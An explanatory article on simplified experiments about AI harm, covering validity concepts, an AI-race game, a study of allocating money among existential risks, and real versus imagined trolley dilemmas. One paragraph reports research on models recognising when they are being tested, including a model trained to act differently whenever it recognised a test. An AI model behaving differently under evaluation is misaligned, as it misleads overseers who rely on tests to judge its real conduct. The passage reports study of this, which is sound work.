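# Simplified experiments on how people reason about AI harm, and how far their results apply to real decisions

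## What is a simplified experiment, and what would make it valid?

A simplified experiment replaces a complex real decision with a small one in which the researcher sets the options, information and payoffs. Psychologists, economists and political scientists use such experiments to study how people reason about harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Participants divide an imaginary budget among risks, say whom a driverless car should hit, or play a short game in which two companies race to build a technology. Behavioural scientists have long asked whether results like these are evidence about decisions outside the study. They split this question into several smaller ones, each corresponding to a kind of validity.

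In September 2026, the AI company OpenAI faced a real decision of the kind these studies are meant to help explain. It announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company's leaders had to decide whether to release Astra, and they had more options than yes or no. They planned a release that limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). They also tightened the isolation of the company's internal systems, one of the protections in OpenAI's *Safety overview*. By November the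 argument had widened to future models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported alarm among staff at OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that they were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to continue training new ones at all.

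*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) is an online study in which participants play a company racing against one opponent and click SAFE or UNSAFE each round. UNSAFE moves the player ahead faster but raises the chance of a setback at the end. Players receive £2 for about 20 minutes' work, plus a bonus of up to £5, and have two minutes for each click. A player who wins the race and then suffers the setback loses their earnings from the game, but nobody else loses anything.

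The click is a toy decision, the choice that the participant actually makes in the experiment. Whether to release a dangerous model is the target decision, the real-world choice that the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about. The stakes are the price of a lunch in the toy decision, but a company's fortunes and perhaps strangers' safety in the target decision. Players risk their own bonus, while a model that breaks into other people's systems injures people who had no say in its release. OpenAI's leaders spent weeks gathering evidence that still left them with a judgement to make, whereas the player has two minutes and needs no evidence, because the screen shows the current risk as an exact percentage.

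Other differences are easier to overlook. With only two buttons, the player can't choose a partial release, a delay or a call to a regulator. The player is anonymous and answers to no one, whereas executives answer to a board, to customers and possibly to a court. A short comprehension test takes the place of years of technical experience. The player also faces a single opponent, while a real laboratory deals with many competitors, governments, users and attackers. Fernández Domingos and Han themselves list features of real races that their game lacks, including many actors, public signals, uncertain capabilities, regulation and reputation.

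An unrealistic feature weakens a study only if the effect being studied depends on that feature. A study can therefore differ from real decisions in many ways without being discredited. For example, if people respond to a rival's lead in the same way for £5 as for £5 billion, the small stakes are harmless. Whether people do respond in the same way is an empirical question that can't be answered by inspecting the experiment.

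### Four kinds of validity

Internal validity is how well a study shows that its treatment caused the difference it observed. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each player to assign them to one of two groups, then tells one group that UNSAFE play carries a risk of up to 10% and tells the other 90%. If the first group clicks UNSAFE more often, and by more than chance would explain, the stated risk caused the difference, because the coin tosses made the groups alike in everything else. Comparisons without random assignment are weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han collected data for their risk levels on different dates, and the mix of players changed between them. South Africans made up 67 of the 97 players at the 10% level and 24 of the 105 at the 60% level. The researchers adjusted for nationality, but anything else that differed between the sessions could still explain a gap between the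 levels.

Construct validity is the degree to which a task or measure captures what it is named after. The button in this game is labelled UNSAFE, and the researcher wants to write about unsafe development. But most people object to unsafe development because of what it may do to others, and in this game the only person who can be harmed is the player. A sceptic could rename the button "gamble with my bonus" without changing any number in the results. So even if a study used perfect random assignment and established what makes people press the button, readers might still learn little from it about safety.

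External validity is the degree to which a finding holds for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes. If the researcher repeated the game with executives from AI companies and got the same result, the finding would have some external validity, because it would hold for a second and very different group. The doubt about the construct would remain, since executives may also gamble with a bonus. The repetition would also change only the people, and a result may fail to carry over for other reasons. *Keep it real* recounts how the psychologist Egon Brunswik complained in the middle of the last century that his field had a double standard, because researchers sample people so as to generalise to a population but generally do not sample tasks or situations. The race study has 338 players in its main analysis and one game. Its error margins cover the uncertainty that comes from having asked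 these people and not others, but not the uncertainty about what would have happened under a different table of payoffs.

Ecological validity is now commonly used to mean how closely a study's task and setting represent the real situation. A researcher could bring engineers and lawyers from AI companies into a boardroom, give them a realistic safety report and let them argue about a release for two days. That study would have high ecological validity. But if every group received the same report, it would have no internal validity as a study of how the stated risk affects the decision, because no group would have a different risk for comparison. The clicking game with the coin toss does isolate the effect of the stated risk, but its setting looks nothing like a boardroom.

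Brunswik coined the term "ecological validity" to mean the correlation between a cue a person can perceive and the thing it indicates. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* gives the example of guessing a stranger's age. The ecological validity of grey hair would be how strongly it correlates with actual age.

*The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) criticizes the newer usage. It argues that researchers often use the phrase to dismiss experiments but seldom explain how they judged the quality they find missing, and that "the real world" is too vague a description of where results should apply. It recommends that researchers specify the context they care about. One of its examples shows why artificiality alone is a poor test. An unfamiliar laboratory room is suitable for studying how small children behave in strange places, but not for studying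 how they behave at home. For AI, following this advice would mean replacing "real decisions about AI risk" with something like "a vote by a company's leaders on releasing a model that has failed a security test while a competitor is a month behind". Researchers could then compare the toy decision with that vote feature by feature and ask which differences could change the answer.

### The kinds of study

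In *A taxonomy of AI experiments*, Alekseev and Strobel (2026) sort experiments into four types by how much AI they contain. Conceptual experiments only mention AI in the instructions. Stylized experiments use an algorithm that the researchers built for the study, quasi-natural ones bring a commercial system such as ChatGPT into a controlled setting, and natural ones observe a system where people ordinarily use it. From the first type to the last, experiments become more realistic but harder to run and suited to a narrower range of questions. Alekseev and Strobel stress that this order does not rank quality and that the research question should determine the choice. Studies of catastrophic harm cluster near the conceptual end because researchers cannot give participants a catastrophic AI.

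The participant's task matters as much as the kind of AI involved. Most studies of AI harm use one of five task formats, and the table shows the typical form of each.

| Kind of study | What the participant does | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignette survey | Reads a short written scenario and says what is right, or what they would do | The conflict between values, in any situation that words can describe | Consequences for anyone; often the chance to propose another option |
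| Incentivised game | Makes choices that determine their pay, usually together with other players' choices | Gain, loss and rivalry; reactions to what others did | Large stakes, harm to outsiders, technical evidence |
| Allocation problem | Divides a fixed sum, often imaginary, among several risks or causes | Scarcity: more for one risk means less for another | Doubt about what the money would achieve; pressure from those who lose out |
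| Advice-taking task | Answers a question, sees an AI system's advice, then keeps or changes the answer | Observable mistakes, including the moment when a person follows bad advice | Serious costs of error; usually professional training and long experience with the system |
| Role-play exercise | Acts as a government, company or official alongside others, often for hours | Several actors, bargaining, options that players invent | Real losses; usually a comparison group and enough repetitions for statistics |

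The rows can overlap. A researcher can recruit doctors for an advice-taking task, or pay participants according to how they divide a budget. The formats also have different weaknesses, which makes agreement between them informative. A vignette survey has no real consequences, whereas choices in a game cost participants money, though the stakes are trivial. A role-play restores the other actors and the open list of options, but no two sessions run alike, so an unusual outcome may reflect one persuasive player.

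### Three things a result may support

Alekseev and Strobel describe a simplified experiment in which Gogoll and Uhl asked participants to hand a numerical task to either another person or an algorithm. The earnings from the task went to a third party, so the choice had a moral side. The algorithm reproduced the performance of earlier human players, and participants saw a sample of both records before choosing. They were three times more likely to pick the human.

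The most modest conclusion is that an effect exists, namely that the participants preferred a human to an equally good algorithm in this task. Internal validity is enough to support that conclusion, but calling the preference "reluctance to let machines decide for others" also requires construct validity. Even the modest conclusion is useful, because it is a counterexample to the belief that people choose between humans and machines on performance alone. The counterexample holds even though the task was artificial.

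A bolder conclusion is that the preference runs in the same direction in other settings, so that hospital managers, for example, will also lean towards the doctor when a diagnostic program performs equally well. To support this, the researcher needs grounds for thinking that nothing in a hospital reverses the preference. If the hospital's insurer favours the program, fear of blame could push managers towards it instead.

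The strongest conclusion predicts the size of the effect in another setting, for instance that managers will prefer the doctor by three to one. For that, the direction must hold, and the researcher must also know how much the effect varies with each relevant difference between the two settings. Suppose a warning cuts risky choices by 12 percentage points among people with no technical training and by 2 points among engineers. A study of the first group would get the direction right for engineers but overstate the size sixfold. Statisticians use the term "transport" for calculating the effect among engineers from the effect in the first group, under stated assumptions about how the groups differ.

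The first conclusion is that the treatment makes a difference in the toy decision. The second is that it makes a difference in the same direction in the target decision, and the third is that the difference in the target decision has a stated size. Much of the disagreement over simplified experiments comes from readers who take a result to mean the third conclusion when the data support only the first.

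### Why researchers cannot test the target decision directly

Hardly anyone could experiment on the real decision by randomly giving some laboratories a close rival and others a comfortable lead, then counting the releases. There are few cases, since Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level. The cases are also not independent, because one company's release changes the position of all its competitors and leaves no unaffected group for comparison. The worst outcomes may be irreversible, and most of the remaining experiments would be unethical. Alekseev and Strobel point out that nobody could run an experiment in which real driverless cars carried out participants' choices and killed people. Technology companies do randomise thousands of harmless features of their AI products, so the obstacle is that these decisions are rare and could cause harm. Researchers could observe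 real decisions without randomising them, but comparing delayed models with undelayed ones would mix up the effect of the delay with the effect of the worry that led to it. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put off training a new model by at least six weeks on safety grounds, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Artificial tests of AI models have a related problem. Developers use staged situations to predict how a model will behave with real users, but a model that recognises the staging may behave differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish tests from real use in 746 transcripts, 413 of them from tests. The score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.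 The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest. These scores show how well models recognise tests when asked, but the evidence on whether recognition changes their behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that models' own remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, and an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently whenever it recognised a test. Human participants usually learn from a consent form that they are in a study, so researchers need only ask how that knowledge affects them.

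## Why study a catastrophe with a toy problem?

Researchers can't run trials on real catastrophes, but that doesn't show that a substitute can teach them anything. Defenders of simplified experiments have offered better reasons, many of them in disputes among psychologists in the 1970s and 1980s. Researchers can control conditions to isolate one cause, and they can measure error when a task has a known correct answer. A general theory has to hold in the laboratory as well as outside it. Some experiments aim to show what people can do, rather than what they usually do. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) could draw on all four reasons for their experiment in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, which asked people to divide money among three threats to human survival.

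### Isolating one cause

Suppose a foundation spends little on the disaster that its directors consider most likely. They may believe that nothing can prevent it, they may find other causes easier to explain to donors, or they may have misjudged the numbers. An outsider can't tell which, because there is no foundation with the same numbers but different donors to compare it with. An experimenter can leave out the donors, assign participants at random and change only the stated probability of the disaster.

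*The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory* (Banaji and Crowder, 1989) defended this kind of control against psychologists who wanted to study memory in daily life instead. Banaji and Crowder asked readers to imagine astronomy with only the naked eye and chemistry without test tubes. Test tubes are artificial, and chemists use them because too many reactions happen at once everywhere else.

A controlled experiment shows that something in the treatment made a difference, but the researcher still has to identify what it was. Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, argue that internal validity alone isn't enough to understand causes. Without assumptions about construct validity, a researcher may mislabel the cause.

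Research on invented food additives shows how this can happen. In a 2009 paper, Song and Schwarz had participants rate the hazard of ten made-up additives. Participants rated the five with hard-to-pronounce names as more harmful than the five with easy names, and Song and Schwarz concluded that ease of reading affects how people perceive risk. Bahník and Vranka later got the same result with the same ten names, but when they generated 50 new names by a standard procedure, they found no relationship between ease of pronunciation and perceived harm. The original result depended on something about those ten names, perhaps that some of the difficult ones happened to sound dangerous.

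*The generalizability crisis* makes a modern version of Brunswik's complaint about unsampled tasks. It argues that psychologists' statistics seldom allow for variation between stimuli, tasks or research sites. One remedy is to use many versions of a task. Elga and colleagues wrote 120 allocation problems, so an oddity in one of them can't explain their result.

### Measuring error against a known answer

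Nobody knows how much the world should spend on preventing an AI catastrophe, so we can't measure how wrong a government's budget is. In a toy problem, researchers set the probabilities and the effect of each dollar, so they can calculate the best allocation and measure how far, and in which direction, a participant departs from it.

The calculation shows an error only in the task as the researchers set it, and a habit that fails there may serve people well elsewhere. Winkler and Murphy (1973), in *Experiments in the Laboratory and the Real World*, discuss the well-known case of conservatism, the tendency to revise a probability by less than the evidence warrants. For example, a bag is equally likely to contain 70% or 30% red chips, and the rest are blue. Someone draws 12 chips, putting each one back, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. Probability theory gives a 97% chance that this is the mostly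 red bag, but a conservative participant gives a figure closer to 50%.

Psychologists drew lessons for real decisions from experiments of this sort. Winkler and Murphy report that by 1973 many apparently thought conservatism depended heavily on the situation. For example, an intelligence analyst who receives 12 reports can seldom assume that they are all accurate and independent. If several come from the same informant, the analyst is right to revise cautiously, but will look irrational if equally cautious in an experiment with a bag of chips.

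### Testing a general theory

The psychologist Douglas Mook's *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) answered critics who dismissed experiments for their unrepresentative samples and artificial settings. Mook argued that researchers often don't intend to generalise from the laboratory to the world. They start from a theory, predict what people should do in the laboratory if it is true, and test that prediction. If people do something else, the theory is wrong as it stands, even if the setting is artificial.

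Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, explained how an experiment tests a theory. If theory T is true, people will show behaviour O under conditions C, so the researcher creates C and looks for O. If O doesn't appear, T is false. If O does appear, T has survived the test but isn't proven, because a rival theory may also imply O.

In Chow's example, Saul Sternberg gave people a list of one, two or four digits to remember, then showed them a single digit and timed how quickly they judged whether it was on the list. If people check all the remembered digits at once, a longer list shouldn't slow them down. If they check one digit at a time and stop at a match, each extra digit should add twice as much time to a correct "no" as to a correct "yes", because they find a match halfway through on average. If they always go through the whole list, both answers should slow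 down equally, which is what Sternberg found. Hardly anyone does this task in daily life, but it can distinguish between the three theories, which observing ordinary remembering would not.

Chow adds that resemblance to real life can make a test worse. Suppose a road is wet, and one person thinks it rained while another thinks somebody washed it. Wet streets in a nearby town resemble the wet road, but either explanation could account for them. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree point to rain, even though they look nothing like a road. Similarly, a faithful copy of a real decision can't distinguish between competing theories if they all already explain how people behave in that decision. Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1982), in *The Concept of External Validity*, similarly concluded that researchers who test theories shouldn't try to maximise external validity in any single study.

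This defence works only for a theory general enough to apply in the laboratory. An experiment on paid volunteers on a website can't refute the claim that finance ministers neglect unlikely disasters, because the claim doesn't cover those volunteers. Even a general theory can survive an unfavourable result, because its defenders may reply that conditions C never held, since the participants misunderstood the task or saw no reason to try. And a result that refutes "people always do this" is compatible with people doing it nineteen times out of twenty. *Beyond External Validity* (Calder, Phillips and Tybout, 1983), a comment on an article by John Lynch, continued to rate external validity as less important than other kinds when the aim is to test theory, but it also proposed an approach that would put external validity on a par with construct validity.

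### Showing what can happen

Mook also argued that an artificial finding can be interesting because it shows what can happen, even if it rarely does. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments are the standard example. An experimenter told participants to give what they believed were electric shocks to another person, and far more of them obeyed than anyone had predicted. W. W. Norton's *The Criteria of Sound Research* acknowledges that few people ever receive such an order, but says Milgram's study helps explain why people have obeyed such orders. The artificial setting even strengthens the finding, because a commander who can punish disobedience could presumably obtain more obedience than a stranger who can't.

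Simplified experiments are a poor guide to how often something happens or how much it matters. *Unjustified generalization* describes many experiments in social psychology as existence proofs, which show that one thing can cause another under tightly controlled conditions. They can't show how much of a real problem that cause explains, although the real problem is often what attracted people to the research. The article's example is stereotype threat, the idea that people score worse on a test when reminded of a stereotype about their group's ability. The effect appeared smaller the more closely the experiments resembled real high-stakes tests.

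An effect found in the laboratory can also reverse in the field. Replication Index's *Social-Psychology Textbook Audit* (2019) quotes a comparison of laboratory and field results by Mitchell (2012), in which effects from social psychology changed direction in the field more often than effects from other branches of psychology. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell recommends judging generality "finding by finding, setting by setting" rather than dismissing laboratory work. In *External validity of social psychological experiments is a concern*, Mora, Klein and colleagues (2022) similarly defend simplified experiments as useful models, provided that researchers combine them with other methods such as interviews and simulations.

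### Dividing $100 million among three risks

Elga and colleagues studied existential risks, the risks of a catastrophe that would end humanity. Each participant played the executive director of an organisation that works to reduce such risks and had an imaginary $100 million to divide among three unnamed disasters. For each disaster, the participant saw the probability that it would occur and how far that probability would fall if the whole budget went to preventing it. Spending half the budget on a disaster achieved half that reduction. The disasters were independent, so if one occurred, the others were just as likely as before. The goal was to minimise the chance that any of the three would happen.

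Humanity has to survive all three disasters, and the chance of surviving several independent disasters is the product of the separate chances. Surprisingly, this means that raising one chance by a few percentage points can help more than raising another by many. Suppose the chance of surviving one disaster is 4% and the chance of surviving another is 40%, so the chance of surviving both is 1.6%. One project would raise the 40% to 80%, and a second would raise the 4% to 9%. The first project would bring the overall chance to 3.2%, and the second would bring it to 3.6%.

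To find the best division of a budget, let s be the probability of surviving a risk before any spending. Let a be its addressability, the amount by which that probability rises if the risk receives the whole budget. If the budget is 1 and the risk receives a share v, the probability of surviving it becomes s + av. For two risks, the quantity to maximise is

(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂).

Taking a₁ and a₂ out of the brackets gives

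a₁a₂ × (s₁/a₁ + v₁) × (s₂/a₂ + v₂).

Spending can't change a₁a₂, so only the two brackets matter. Their sum is always s₁/a₁ + s₂/a₂ + 1, however the director divides the money. When two positive numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal. For example, 5 × 5 is 25, while 4 × 6 is 24. The director should therefore spend on the risk with the lower s/a until the two brackets are equal, then divide any remaining money evenly. If the money runs out first, the other risk gets nothing.

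Elga and colleagues call s/a the "complacency" of a risk, because a high value means the risk is already fairly safe or money does little to reduce it. They prove the rule for any number of risks, assuming the budget is too small to eliminate any of them. Each funded risk receives an equal share of the budget, plus the average complacency of the funded risks minus its own. Risks with higher complacency therefore receive less, and those above a cut-off receive nothing.

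Suppose one risk has a survival probability of 0.2 and an addressability of 0.4, and a second has 0.6 and 0.3. Their ratios of survival probability to addressability are 0.5 and 2. Spending the whole budget on the first risk raises its ratio only to 1.5, still below 2, so all the money should go to that risk. Overall survival is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. An even split gives 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, a sixth lower.

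If the second survival probability falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and nothing else changes, the ratios become 0.5 and 1. With the budget of 1 they add up to 2.5, so each bracket should reach 1.25, which takes 0.75 of the money for risk 1 and 0.25 for risk 2. Overall survival is then 0.5 × 0.375 = 0.1875. An even split misallocates a quarter of the budget but still gives 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18. The loss is only 4%, because near an optimum of this kind the loss grows with the square of the misallocation. A large error in spending can therefore reduce survival very little. The main measures of error that Elga and colleagues report compare shares of the budget, so they don't directly measure how much safety the participants gave up.

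### What the participants did

Elga and colleagues recruited 3,603 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They analysed the answers of 2,072 and excluded the rest for failing a catch trial, a check for participants who weren't paying attention or hadn't understood. Each participant solved six of the 120 problems and was paid a flat $3, however carefully they answered.

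The task had three versions. In the first experiment, each problem stated how much spending would reduce the probability of a disaster. A second group instead read how much spending would increase the probability of avoiding it. A third group read the same and also saw the factor by which full funding would multiply that probability. For instance, the factor would be 3 if funding could raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, and 1.5 for an increase from 0.6 to 0.9. This factor equals 1 + a/s, so participants no longer had to work out the ratio that decides the best allocation. About 35% of participants failed the catch trial in the first version and 34% in the second, but 59% failed in the third.

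In the first experiment, participants spread the money too evenly across the three risks. Elga and colleagues measured evenness by entropy, which is 0 when all the money goes to one risk and about 1.10 when each risk gets a third. The best allocations averaged 0.83 and the participants' averaged 1.03. Averaging across people may explain some of this gap, because if two people each put all their money on a different risk, their average is an even split.

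Participants also gave too little extra money to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive, though they correctly gave more to risks on which money would achieve more. To describe this pattern, Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule. It gives a risk a higher score if its survival probability is lower or its addressability is higher, each relative to the other risks, and then converts the scores into shares of the budget. Two weights set how strongly survival probability and addressability affect the score. The table compares the weights that best reproduce the optimal allocations with those that best reproduce participants' allocations.

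| Allocations to which the rule was fitted | Weight on survival probability | Weight on addressability |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal allocations | 3.63 | 2.98 |
| Participants, first version | 0.97 | 2.39 |
| Participants, chance of avoiding disaster | 0.34 | 2.94 |
| Participants, with multiplying factors added | 0.40 | 3.31 |

The rule's predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with average allocations in the first experiment, compared with 0.74 for the optimal formula. The rule had an advantage because Elga and colleagues chose its two weights to fit these data, and the optimal formula has no adjustable weights. The rule still matched the allocations better after they corrected for that.

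Participants received a flat $3 payment, so some may have answered carelessly. Random answers would put about a third of the money on each risk on average, which could make spending look too even. But they would also shrink both weights by roughly the same proportion. In the first experiment, the weight on addressability was 80% of its optimal value, while the weight on survival probability was only 27% of its optimal value. Careless answering can explain part of the evenness, but not why participants neglected survival probability so much more than addressability.

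Applying the weights from the first experiment to the two worked cases gives a rough sense of how much the rule lowers survival, although Elga and colleagues fitted those weights to problems with three risks. When the best choice is to spend everything on risk 1, the rule gives it about 70% of the money, and overall survival is 0.33 instead of 0.36. When the best split is 0.75 and 0.25, the rule gives risk 1 about 63%, and survival falls by less than 1%.

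Rewording the problems didn't help. Average allocations in the three versions correlated with one another at 0.83 to 0.90, and a regression that allowed for the shares adding up to 1 found no significant effect of wording. Elga and colleagues also report a test in which the difference between versions is exactly zero, but this result is uninformative because three shares of one budget always average a third.

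This null result is good evidence that the new wordings failed to improve decisions, but weaker evidence that wording makes no difference. The catch trial removed far more people from the version with multiplying factors, so those who remained may have been unusually attentive or good with numbers. Talking about survival also went with worse allocations, if anything. The weight on survival probability was less than half as large in both new versions as in the first, and the correlation with the optimal allocations fell from 0.74 to 0.52.

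### What follows for decisions about AI

The experiment shows that people can have a clear goal and all the relevant numbers and still fail to divide money in the way that best serves the goal. The direction of participants' errors suggests difficulty with multiplicative objectives. If the goal had been to maximise the sum of the survival probabilities, the best choice would have been to spend everything on the most addressable risk, whatever the starting probabilities. The starting probabilities matter only because the goal is to maximise a product, and participants neglected them more than anything else.

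Elga and colleagues tested whether participants were simply maximising the sum by mistake, and found that this strategy fits the data poorly. They suggest that people rely on rules of thumb better suited to sums than to products. But spreading money too evenly would be an error whether the goal was a sum or a product, and earlier researchers found that people also divide retirement savings too evenly. No comparison group solved the same problems with a sum as the goal, so Elga and colleagues couldn't measure how much of the error comes from multiplication and how much from a general liking for even splits.

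The experiments did not test how governments allocate money against AI risk. None of the disasters in the problems was caused by AI, and no participant had to deal with a legislature or a lobbyist. Elga and colleagues say researchers should repeat the study with policymakers before drawing stronger recommendations. They also note that people might use a different strategy in a concrete setting than with abstract risks described by two numbers. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) supports this caution, arguing that whether a laboratory result generalises depends on the meaning participants give to the task and their own actions, not on surface resemblance to real life. Participants may have seen the problem as a decision about human extinction or as arithmetic they were paid $3 to complete.

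Elga and colleagues also acknowledge that they assumed linear returns, so that the last million dollars achieves as much as the first. Real projects usually bring diminishing returns, because organisations fund the most promising work first. Spreading money across risks could therefore be sensible for a real foundation, even though it looks like a bias in the experiment. For example, if the benefit grows with the square root of spending, half the budget achieves about 71% of what the whole budget would. In the earlier case, where everything should go to risk 1 under linear returns, putting everything there still gives a survival chance of 0.36, but an even split now gives 0.39. The best division is roughly three quarters to risk 1 and one quarter to risk 2, which gives 0.41. The participants' rule would assign 70% to risk 1, which gives almost exactly the same chance.

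The risks in the experiment were also enormous. Elga and colleagues drew the survival probabilities at random between 1% and 99%. In one example the three disasters have probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which leaves humanity less than one chance in a thousand before any spending. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about doing the most good with limited resources, Elga agreed with a commenter that the effect makes very little difference when every risk is close to zero. In his example, people have a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another. A small improvement on the first adds only 10% more to overall survival than the same improvement on the second. A funder who puts the dangers from AI and pandemics at a few per cent each can therefore add up the reductions that each project offers, as people do with ordinary purchases, and lose little.

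The two risks may not be independent either. If advanced AI made it easier to design a dangerous virus, money spent on controlling AI would also reduce the risk of a pandemic, and the chance of surviving both would not equal the chance of surviving one multiplied by the chance of surviving the other.

Elga and colleagues suggest that advisers could offer decision-makers several complete budgets instead of presenting interventions one by one. Each budget would be labelled with an estimate of how much it would reduce the overall risk, meaning the chance that any of the catastrophes occurs. None of the three versions of the task presented the choice this way, so the experiment gives no direct evidence that it would help. The proposal would at least spare decision-makers the multiplication, since they would only have to pick the largest reduction. But somebody would still have to estimate the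 reductions, and for AI the probabilities used in those estimates are disputed.

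## Do people do what they say they would do?

Elga and colleagues gave participants imaginary money to spend on imaginary disasters. Most research on public attitudes to AI risk has the same limitation, because it asks people how worried they are or what they would do. Their answers are useful evidence about behaviour only if imagined choices resemble real ones.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed more than 10,000 people news headlines about AI in three online experiments. Some headlines warned of catastrophe, and others described immediate harms or benefits. People who read about catastrophe became more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms. A separate study, with 1,794 participants, tested how vividness affects people's response to AI risk. In a third study, participants read a vignette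 about a rival state's AI, and 38% authorised a strike to stop it.

Concern in a survey might stand for a vote, a donation, a letter to a legislator or a refusal to use a product. These all take time or money, and they usually come weeks or months after someone has read a headline. Survey participants usually rate their concern within minutes and give up nothing by doing so. The imagined strike could stand for a head of state's order or for the public's approval afterwards. Ordinary voters never have to give such an order, but they do judge the leaders who give it.

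Nobody can check the answers about the strike against real strikes, but psychologists have compared imagined and real choices about smaller harms. Researchers use the term "hypothetical bias" for the gap between what people choose when the stakes are imaginary and when they are real.

### Five mice or one

In the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot proposed in 1967, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it to another track, where it will kill one person instead. Consequentialists judge an act by its outcome, so they favour pulling the lever. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as harming an innocent person, can be wrong even when they reduce the total harm. Psychologists have asked people about versions of this dilemma for decades, and researchers have extended it to driverless cars.

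Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave students at Ghent University in Belgium a version of the trolley dilemma that appeared to be real. In the laboratory, each student saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the machine would give the five mice a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. The experimenter then started the timer and stayed in the room without speaking. When the timer ran out, no mouse received a shock, and a second experimenter explained the deception.

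One to two weeks earlier, the same students had completed an online questionnaire with ten trolley-style dilemmas about people. They rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate it would be to sacrifice someone to save more people. They also answered questions about their personality, including their empathy, enjoyment of difficult thinking and psychopathic traits. A separate group of students rated the ten dilemmas, then read a description of the laboratory with the mice and said whether they would press the button.

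The study compared 192 students who faced the real dilemma with 83 who answered an imagined version, but accounts of its size differ. According to the original paper, 208 students completed the questionnaire for the real dilemma, but 15 of them didn't come to the laboratory and one withdrew on seeing the equipment. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations* reports that 192 students completed the questionnaire, but that is the number who went on to face the mice. The British Psychological Society's *Psychology’s favourite moral thought experiment doesn’t predict real-world behaviour* gives nearly 300 participants, which fits the total of 291 students in both groups before the 16 dropped out.

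In the imagined version, 34% of students would have left the five mice to receive the shock, but only 16% did so in the real version. The difference was statistically significant and ran against a prominent theory of moral judgement, which holds that emotion drives people's refusal to harm one individual for the sake of several. Real mice should arouse more emotion than a written description of mice, so the theory predicts more refusals in the real version.

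The comparison has weaknesses. Bostyn and colleagues drew both groups from one pool of students but don't describe assigning them at random. The experiment also relied on students believing the shock was real, and afterwards they were on average 55% sure that no shock would have come, though only 12 were completely certain. Most had still felt very uncomfortable (the average was 5.3 on a 7-point scale), and the results were much the same without the most sceptical students.

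With that much doubt, the "real" group was responding to something like an even chance of hurting an animal. The doubt could have narrowed or widened the gap between real and imagined choices. If sceptical students treated the situation as another thought experiment, the gap would have been larger had they fully believed it was real. But pressing a button is easier for someone who suspects that it does nothing, and in that case some of the extra pressing came from disbelief.

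It's also unclear what a student who didn't press had decided. Bostyn and colleagues counted inaction as a deontological choice, so a student who hesitated for 20 seconds was classified with one who refused on principle. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of the theory about emotion, objects to the general practice of labelling "do something" as utilitarian and "do nothing" as deontological, which assumes the theory when classifying the data. But hesitation can't explain the direction of the result, because the students who had only 20 seconds to act did so more often.

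### Did earlier answers predict the real choice?

Bostyn and colleagues also tested whether the questionnaire predicted who would press the button. Students who were more willing to sacrifice one person in the questionnaire's ten dilemmas were also more likely to say they would press the button in the imagined mouse dilemma (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no association). In the real dilemma, the odds ratio was 1.35, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1. None of the personality measures predicted the real choice either.

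The study found no clear connection between the students' questionnaire answers and what they did in the laboratory, but the answers had some connection with how they experienced the real dilemma. Students who had been more willing to sacrifice one person in the questionnaire pressed the button faster, felt less doubt about their decision and were less uncomfortable.

Psychologists published four commentaries on the experiment in 2019. One, by Evans and Brandt, pointed out a gap in the statistics, since a link can be significant in one group and not in another without the two links differing significantly. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets accepted the point in their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), and conceded that they had not recruited enough people to test the difference properly.

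The data cannot show whether the questionnaire was useless for predicting real behaviour or predicted it as well as it predicted the imagined choice. The published odds ratio and test statistic for the real dilemma imply a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 2.7. That range includes both 1, which would mean no association, and 2.14, the odds ratio for the imagined version. The range for the imagined version is roughly 1.1 to 4.3.

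Bostyn and Roets still argued that the study was good evidence against a link with real behaviour. They calculated that the larger, real-life sample had a 97% chance of detecting a link as strong as the one in the imagined version. Judging by the width of the range above, the chance was closer to 50%, partly because only about 31 of the 192 students refused to press, which left few refusals for the questionnaire to predict.

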